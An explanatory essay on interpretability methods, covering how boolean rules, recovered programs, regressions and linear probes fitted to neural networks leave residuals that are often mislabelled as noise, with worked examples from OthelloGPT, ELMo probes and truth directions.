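# How interpretability analyses choose model classes and treat the residual as noise

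## What is left over when a simple model is fitted to a neural network?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes. Large networks have billions of weights, so researchers seldom attempt a complete description. They usually fit a simpler model, such as a logical rule or a weighted sum, to part of the network, report how well it fits, and set aside whatever it misses.

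Researchers often call what a simple model leaves out "noise". Whether that label is accurate depends on what the remainder contains, what it does inside the network, and which simple model the researcher chose, because a different model leaves a different remainder.

### Activations, model classes and residuals

Each layer of a neural network takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer before, multiplies it by weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new vector on. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector computed for a given input is called the layer's activation, and each entry is the output of one unit, or neuron.

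Researchers use the word feature for a property that a network represents, for example that a text is in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input, because overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other.

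An analyst first chooses a model class, which is the set of descriptions to allow, and then fits it by searching for the member that comes closest to the network. Four model classes recur in interpretability work. Boolean rules treat quantities as true or false and combine them with AND, OR and NOT. Regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of chosen variables, and a linear probe is a regression or classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which activations vary most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that PCA cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, which is a limitation if the layer uses superposition. Sparse dictionaries, usually sparse autoencoders (SAEs), rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions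 from a large learned set.

The residual is the network's actual activation or output minus the fitted model's prediction. (It differs from the "residual stream", a running sum of layer outputs in transformers, the networks behind current language models.) The usual score for a fit is R². *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the residual's squared size divided by the variance of the activation or output being fitted, so it equals 1 − R².

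R² measures how large the residual is. Researchers use ablation to test whether a part of the network matters. They remove the part or overwrite it, for instance with zero or its average over many inputs, and see what changes downstream.

### One unit, two descriptions

Suppose a unit receives two bits, a and b, and outputs 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). One analyst allows only boolean rules and chooses AND, which gives 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Another allows only additive regressions, in which each bit contributes separately. The output averages 0.65 when a is 1 and 0.05 when a is 0, so the coefficient of a is 0.6. The corresponding averages for b are 0.55 and 0.15, so its coefficient is 0.4. The best-fitting regression is −0.15 + 0.6a + 0.4b.

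| Input (a, b) | Output | AND | Residual of AND | Regression | Residual of regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.15 |

The four outputs have a mean of 0.35, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.61. The squared residuals of AND add up to 0.10, so its R² is 1 − 0.10/0.61, or about 0.84. The squared residuals of the regression add up to 0.09, which gives almost the same R², about 0.85.

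The two analysts would nevertheless publish different findings. The first would report that the unit detects a and b occurring together, and the second that each bit raises the output separately, with a counting 1.5 times as much as b. Each analyst discards the other's finding as residual. The residual of AND is 0.3 when only a is present and 0.1 when only b is, which reflects the separate influence of the two bits. The residual of the regression is +0.15 when the bits agree and −0.15 when they differ. This pattern is the interaction, the part of the output that depends on the combination of bits.

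A richer family of models would keep both. The formula 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.6ab reproduces all four outputs and leaves no residual. But a formula of this form, with a constant added, has four adjustable numbers for four inputs and can match any four outputs, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the formula is the right description.

Changing the model family or the mix of inputs also breaks the near tie, even though the unit stays the same. If the first analyst may choose the rule's two output levels instead of using 0 and 1, the best levels are about 0.13 and 1, and R² rises to 0.92. If each bit is 1 on only a tenth of inputs, independently of the other, the R² of plain AND drops to about 0.47, while a refitted regression scores about 0.83.

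Families can differ far more than this in how much they leave unexplained. Shi and colleagues work through a case of superposition in which one number stores two features. Each feature equals 1 on a small fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the stored number is the first feature minus the second. The best linear reading of either feature has an R² of one half, however rare the features are. A reading that uses ReLUs can recover the first feature from positive values and the second from negative values. It fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. An analyst who allowed only linear readings would count half of each feature's variance as unexplained, even though no noise had been added to the stored number.

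Trained networks show the same ambiguity, at least when they are small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. They then looked for explanations built from logic gates, mapping activations to 0 or 1. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour without error, and they found several consistent ways to read each of these parts as logic gates. Each explanation accounts for the output perfectly but leaves out variation inside the network, because mapping activations to 0 or 1 drops every difference between activations that share a label.

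### Noise in a deterministic network

In a laboratory measurement, noise comes from outside the model. A thermometer's electronics make its readings of the same water vary, and the average of a hundred readings is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. Statisticians write the measurement as y = f(x) + ε, where ε stands for unrecorded influences.

A trained network with the same weights and the same input produces the same activations at every layer, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Chatbots give varying answers to the same question because a separate step draws the next word or word fragment at random from probabilities that the network has already computed. Without that sampling step, their output would also be the same each time.

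The residual is an exact function of the input. Let f(x) be the network's activation on input x and g(x) the fitted model's version of it. The residual is r(x) = f(x) − g(x), and since x fixes both terms, it fixes r(x) too. Running the network repeatedly on the same input therefore gives the same residual each time, and averaging over the runs does not reduce it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, writes the autoencoder's error as a function, SaeError(x), where x denotes the activation.

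A residual can still look random to someone who records only part of the input. Suppose the unit above also received a third bit, which raised or lowered the output by 0.05, and the analyst recorded only a and b. Outputs for the same a and b would then scatter, as thermometer readings do. The scatter would disappear once the analyst recorded the third bit.

When Shi and colleagues extend their model of an activation beyond a sum of features, they add a leftover term to allow for "unmodeled structure or noise". For one derivation, they make the standard assumptions that this term is independent of the features and averages zero. That is reasonable as a step in a derivation, but in a trained network the leftover and the features are both functions of the same input, so their independence needs checking.

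The check can also mislead. In the two-bit example, with all four inputs equally common, the regression's residual averages zero and is statistically independent of a alone and of b alone. Testing it against one bit at a time would therefore show no relationship, even though the two bits together determine it completely.

### Three meanings of "noise"

Since the residual is not measurement error, a researcher who calls it noise could be making any of at least three other claims, each of which requires different evidence.

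Some people who call the residual noise mean that it is random in origin. Chance enters a network during training. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on precision in interpretability, lists the sources: errors and irrelevant detail in the training data, which examples the data happened to include, and the random starting weights and order of training. He also lists a source that isn't random, the gap between a smooth mathematical function and the closest approximation that a network of a given design can compute. Once training stops, the effects of chance are fixed in the weights and stay the same every time the network runs. The natural test is to retrain from different starting weights, since quirks that came from chance should change from one training run to the next.

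Others call a residual noise if it has no known description shorter than a list of its values. This is also called structureless error, and the definition doesn't depend on where the error came from. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks patternless to anyone who lacks the program. The regression's residual in the two-bit example is not noise in this sense, because "+0.15 if the bits agree, −0.15 if not" describes it fully.

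An analyst who finds no pattern in the residual may have looked in the wrong place, and a bell-shaped histogram doesn't show that the residual is random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts a conjecture by Gao and colleagues, whose fitted curve implied that some SAE error would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggested that activations might contain components denser than the features a sparse dictionary is meant to capture, such as Gaussian noise. Such a component could follow a Gaussian distribution across inputs and still take exactly the same value whenever a given input is repeated.

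The third claim is that removing the residual does not change the network's behaviour. Whether this holds depends on what the rest of the network does with the output. Suppose the two-bit unit feeds a later unit that switches on above 0.5. The real output, AND and the regression all exceed 0.5 only for (1,1), so either model could replace the unit without changing behaviour. If the threshold is 0.2 instead, the later unit switches on whenever a is 1 with the real output, only when both bits are 1 with AND, and when either bit is 1 with the regression. Replacing the unit with either model would then change the network's behaviour.

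Size is therefore a poor guide to relevance, and Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model that supports this. Researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a small part, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the small part for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. These percentages need caution because they come from a company's own report on models that outsiders cannot inspect, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication.

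The three claims are not always true together. If a network has memorised a training example that was mislabelled by accident, the memory is random in origin, but it determines the network's answer on that example. Elhage and colleagues also call interference between features in superposition "noise", because it disturbs the reading of any single feature. But this interference comes from the other features present and the overlaps between their directions, and someone who knew both could compute it exactly.

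### What a claim of understanding has to cover

This matters beyond vocabulary because many researchers want more than a convenient summary of a network. Mechanistic interpretability studies the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, and Sharkey and colleagues, in their review of its open problems, set a demanding standard for understanding a network's decisions. They require the ability to use knowledge of those mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

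By that standard, a residual is a gap in understanding until someone shows otherwise. An analyst who reports that the two-bit unit computes AND is predicting how every later unit that takes its output as input will behave, and that prediction fails at a threshold of 0.2. A good average score doesn't reveal this failure. The review reports the same difficulty in full-scale models. Some analyses of language models add "error nodes", which carry whatever a sparse dictionary failed to reconstruct, so that the total still matches the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues consider this inadequate because these nodes contain "everything else".

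They also regard a description of what a component does as a hypothesis until it has survived tests, and they write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in their field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate within a statistical model and testing it against explicit alternatives. For the two-bit unit, that would mean comparing AND with the additive regression before reporting either.

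Demanding an exact account of a neural network would be unreasonable. Vaintrob argues that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and he rejects both the coarsest and the finest scales. A table of which words tend to follow which short sequences closes most of the gap in loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) between an untrained language model and a large modern one, but it would not count as an explanation of the modern model. An interpretation that had to cover every accident of training and every memorised example would be useless.

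How much can stay unexplained depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues note that monitoring a model for a single kind of behaviour may require understanding it only over a narrow range of tasks, while formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, might require understanding it over the whole range. A residual that can safely be ignored in monitoring could therefore invalidate such a proof.

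## What do boolean rules and recovered programs leave out?

Before searching for a boolean rule, an analyst has to convert a neuron's continuous activations into yes-or-no values, usually by counting the neuron as "on" above a chosen threshold. The analyst then scores the rule against these values rather than the original activations, so the score doesn't measure what the conversion lost.

The recovered rule can also depend on the threshold. For the two-bit unit in the previous section, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 changes the rule from OR to AND, and each rule perfectly matches the data thresholded at its value.

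### What the threshold discards

Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, which process images. Each unit applies the same small filter across the whole image and produces a map of activations, one for each position. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) set a separate threshold for each unit so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, lie above it. Activations above the threshold become ones, however strong they were, and the other 99.5% become zeros.

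This would lose little if a neuron influenced the network's output mainly when it was highly active. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested that assumption on an image classifier called ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero, measured the change in accuracy and loss on each image, and ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron. On average, the top 0.2% of images accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Highly activating images matter more than average ones, but most of the effect comes from the rest. (The percentages refer to whole images and not to positions within them, so they can't be applied directly to the 0.5% threshold, although Oikarinen and Weng expect similar problems there.)

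A neuron's lower activations can also represent a different concept. One neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a rule fitted above a high threshold would miss the dogs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) shows that moving the threshold changes which kinds of concept appear in the explanation. Its method groups a unit's activations into several ranges and fits a formula to each. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives each concept its own interval, calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on inputs that contain the concept. Both methods keep more information than a single threshold does, but they still ignore differences within a range.

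### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise types of scene. Their test images had pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours. Each concept, such as water, therefore has a mask for every image, which is 1 at the pixels that show the concept and 0 elsewhere. Each unit's thresholded activations, enlarged to the size of the image, form another mask.

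The score for an explanation is its intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels where both masks are 1 divided by the number where at least one is. Identical masks score 1 and masks with no overlap score 0. IoU penalizes explanations that are too broad, which is an advantage over recall, the share of a neuron's active inputs that an explanation covers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active only for pets. "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, but only "pet" has an IoU of 1, because "animal" also covers inputs for which the neuron is inactive.

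The beam search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It extends each of these with another concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and again keeps the ten best formulas. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length. A typical result is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Single concepts reached an average IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised it to 0.099, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general.

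Even an IoU of 0.099 is low. If the formula and the unit cover equally many pixels, they share about 18% of them, so 82% of the unit's thresholded activations lie outside the formula. The threshold keeps only the top 0.5% of activations. Part of the improvement with length may also come from flexibility, since La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

Mu and Andreas acknowledge "considerable unexplained behavior" and suggest that it could come from noisy activations, neuron errors, or concepts that the labels don't include. One of their examples supports the last explanation. The best short formula for one unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three objects that all have vertical rails. The dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the search approximated the concept with objects that contain them.

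Some of the remainder comes from the search for a formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed the first algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula the method allows. When concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the explanations that beam search found were not the best available.

The guarantee covers only formulas that use each concept once and add concepts one at a time. That excludes "(dog AND grass) OR (car AND road)", which joins two pairs. The permitted operators also never return true when both inputs are false, so a formula is false wherever none of its concepts is present, even if the unit is highly active there. Even an optimal search therefore leaves a residual that depends on which formulas are allowed and which labels are available.

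### Programs from recurrent networks

A formula for one unit doesn't explain how the units work together. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a method called MIPS to try to replace entire networks with Python programs. They worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Two functions define such a network. The new hidden state is hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), where xᵢ is the current input, and the output is yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

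MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task with 100% accuracy on test data. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. Next it collects the hidden states. If they form 2ᵇ clusters, it treats them as b bits, and if they lie on a grid, it converts each grid point to integers. For example, one-dimensional states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 lie on a grid with spacing 1.5, so they become the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

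Once every state has a discrete label, f and g become lookup tables. The last step, symbolic regression, searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables. In the network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry. The recovered program adds column by column, much as people do on paper.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning that it produced a program with 100% accuracy for each. In January 2024, Michaud and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, which solved 30 of the tasks from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in all 30 of MIPS's failures, a network performed the task without error but MIPS could not recover a program from it.

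Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of MIPS's failures. Sometimes the hidden states lay near a grid but not close enough, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong and symbolic regression failed. They attribute this to "noise and non-linearity", and note that a person could often see the right formula despite the wrong entries. In other cases the network did not use discrete states. When the task was to report the most frequent integer in a list, the networks stored information in continuous variables, which MIPS cannot represent.

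Rounding a state to the nearest cluster or grid point discards its distance from that point. In the 32 solved tasks, programs without this distance were fully accurate, so it was irrelevant to the answers. In the tasks about the most frequent integer, the same rounding removed information that the network was using.

### Programs from transformers

The most developed recent attempt, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), translates small trained transformers into a version of RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. But the exact program is usually far too long to read. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the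 program had 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues then remove every part that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replace learned matrices with simple named operations. The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent. The program for a one-layer network on the same task also shrank to three lines, from 56.

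They count a translation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a successful program may still disagree with the network on up to 10%. The test does measure faithfulness, because it compares the program with the network itself, whereas MIPS checks its programs against the correct answers to the task.

The method's success depended largely on whether a network could handle longer inputs than those it was trained on. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which Huang and colleagues had networks with this ability, and failed on the three for which they had none. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages where networks had this ability and for none of the other three.

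Huang and colleagues think the method failed on networks that did not generalise because those networks probably contain no short program to recover. That is plausible, but the method can also fail when its own assumptions do not hold, so a failed translation doesn't prove that there is no short program. For example, on networks trained on nested brackets, the method recovered programs for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but for a depth of 3 it could not replace layer normalisation with a linear operation. The depth-3 network may still use a short program.

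### Logic circuits or many partial rules?

One argument for boolean descriptions is that trained networks are best viewed as circuits in the computer-science sense, meaning sets of logic gates connected by wires. (Interpretability researchers also use "circuit" for the parts of a network that perform a particular task.) Computers store every number in a finite number of bits, so a trained network is already a function from input bits to output bits. Networks also often work nearly as well when engineers round their weights to far fewer bits, which suggests that small differences in the weights matter little. On this view, the finished network is essentially discrete, and continuous values are needed mainly for training, which proceeds by small adjustments.

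*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) proposes that a layer represents each feature by a code over its neurons, and that an analyst can read from the weights both the codes and the boolean formulas they compute. Most of the evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer.

The argument from finite precision is correct, but any computation on a finite number of bits can be written as a circuit, so calling a network a circuit doesn't narrow down what it computes. An analyst needs a circuit short enough to understand, and an exact one may be enormous. Among the programs that Huang and colleagues recovered, the 16-million-line translation leaves out almost nothing but is unreadable, while the three-line version is readable because it allows some mismatch.

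The main reply to the circuit view is that a trained network may contain no compact algorithm, only many partial rules that together usually give the right answer. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Some of the evidence comes from OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on random games of the board game Othello, which predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in it that follows a local rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is only roughly right because it leaves out the pieces' colours, which affect whether a move captures them.

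Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, then converted the branches that led to high activations into an OR of ANDs. In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons (about 45%). So most neurons in that layer did not qualify as rule-based, and the rules for those that did could still leave up to 30% of the variance unexplained. A tree of this depth also cannot fully capture a rule with five conditions joined by AND.

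To test whether the rules described real causes, Singh and colleagues chose a pattern of pieces that makes a move legal, set the neurons associated with that pattern to zero, and measured how often the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value. Leaving out squares near the centre, where neurons seem to share more work, the probability fell that far in 34% of positions where the chosen pattern made the move legal, and in 8% where a different pattern did. Zeroing the neurons therefore had the predicted effect, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

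Heuristics don't fully explain every game-playing network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its output depends heavily on these representations. An analyst who searched only for rules about the current arrangement of pieces could easily miss this.

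The most detailed evidence for heuristics in general-purpose language models concerns arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One, for example, was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range.

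Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of heuristic by hand. They assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated it and the prompts the heuristic predicted had an overlap score above 0.6. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation. The other 9% had no clearly identifiable pattern, and even a classified neuron could depart considerably from its rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to several heuristics supporting each answer.

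They selected the important neurons using only prompts that the model answered correctly, "to reduce noise", but they also examined its mistakes. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts, the incorrect ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average. If each heuristic were simply true or false, one would expect the incorrect prompts to have too few matches. But the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller on those prompts. The sample is small, but the difference lies in how strongly the neurons acted, which a list of true-or-false rules does not record.

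## What do regression and linear probes leave out?

A regression keeps the strength of an activation, which a true-or-false rule discards, but it assumes that each variable contributes separately and in proportion to its size. Interpretability researchers mostly use regression in the form of linear probes, which predict a known property from the activations, the reverse of the two-bit example.

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records each input's activation h at one layer, and labels each input with the property of interest, such as whether a sentence is true. For a yes-or-no property, researchers usually use logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant (w·h + b), and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher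 then reports the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

The weights w define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activation lies along it. In a layer with 512 dimensions, the probe does not use the other 511. It also gets some inputs wrong, and an analyst may blame those errors on noise in the network.

Suppose a layer stores two bits in two separate neurons, and the property of interest is whether exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, so an analyst who allows only linear probes could wrongly conclude that the layer lacks the information. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four, but the network may never have computed whether exactly one bit was 1. In that case, the analyst would be attributing the probe's calculation to the network.

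### Testing a probe on random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, using probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

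| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, did not help.

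The flexible probe also made different mistakes from the linear probe. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect it separately detected a plural-looking ending and a proper noun, then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe guess the part of speech.

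Restricting probes to simple functions can lower their accuracy, however. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe (a linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words) scored 89.0% and a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The larger probe also scored 92.0% on the random version of the task, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang tuned both probes for selectivity, the gap between them narrowed to 1.8 points.

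*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for looking nothing like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although a separate analysis had found it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes instead by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe takes more bits, so the score penalises it without separate tuning.

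A control task is most useful when it tests for a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant them. Activations early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 in AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks successes above failures and is 0.5 at chance.

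A probe might be highly selective even though it computes the property itself. For example, a small probe that can't memorise thousands of random labels might still be able to combine two stored bits by a simple rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

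### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Both errors arose in work on OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal Othello moves. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not boards. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) fitted probes to each layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error of a linear probe on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on the random network still got about 25% wrong. The nonlinear probe was therefore detecting something the network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

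Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whether it belonged to the current player, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With the black and white labels in the same tests, linear probes stayed at about 75% and nonlinear probes peaked at 98.7%.

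A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is, and "yours" otherwise. It is therefore black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Colour depends on an interaction between whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", like the interaction that the additive regression missed in the two-bit unit.

The size of the error fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes in the two papers scored between 75% and 80%. Most of their error therefore probably came from missing the interaction between ownership and turn, rather than from noise.

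The nonlinear probe had correctly shown that the information was present, but it probably computed the colour itself by combining ownership with turn. Comparing its results with those from a random network could not reveal this, because that comparison tests whether the network learned the information, not how it stores it.

To test whether the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions, Nanda and colleagues edited its activations in 1,000 test positions. They changed the owner of a disc by adding the relevant direction at each layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The earlier method, which used the nonlinear probe to adjust activations step by step, averaged 0.12 errors.

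Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". They give the example of a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects, a quantity used in the formula for gravity. An analyst would call this representation nonlinear when probing for distance but linear when probing for squared distance. Even when one set of variables works, others may be worth trying.

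The board representation itself doesn't seem to be specific to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

An almost perfect probe did not explain everything OthelloGPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves at least one layer before the probe could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that when few squares are empty, the network also uses simpler circuits that don't need the full board.

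### Two directions for the same concept

Probes can give different directions even when the property is linear and the analyst has chosen the right variables. Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates two classes of activations, while a simpler method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that this mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression uses all the training activations and may separate the classes better.

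*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows why the two directions differ. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), by +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. An unrelated feature, such as sentence length, moves it along (0.6, 0.8) by −2, 0 or +2, equally often for true and false statements. The effect of length averages out, so the difference between the class means is (2, 0), which points in the direction of truth.

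But reading activations along that direction is unreliable, because length also affects the first coordinate. A true statement with a length value of −2 has a first coordinate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it looks false. A third of all statements fall on the wrong side of zero. Logistic regression converges on (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the length direction. Every true statement has a value of +0.8 along this direction, and every false one has −0.8.

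The mean difference is better than the logistic direction for steering, which means adding a direction to activations to change what the network does. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement makes it true and leaves length unchanged. Moving 1.6 units along the logistic direction has the same effect on truth but shifts length by −1.2. This is because the logistic direction includes a correction for whatever else varies in the data, which helps an analyst detect the concept but causes side effects in steering.

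An analyst who starts from the mean difference can correct for how activations vary within each class in a separate step, by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark recommend this only for data resembling the training set. In their experiments on true and false statements with Llama 2 models, mean-difference probes classified about as accurately as other probes, and interventions using the directions these probes found had more effect on the models' outputs.

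The mean difference removes an unrelated feature only if that feature is balanced between the classes. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to the text. A direction fitted to those statements alone could therefore mix truth with plausibility. When they added "not" to the statements, the correlation became −0.63, so training on both versions helps separate truth from plausibility.

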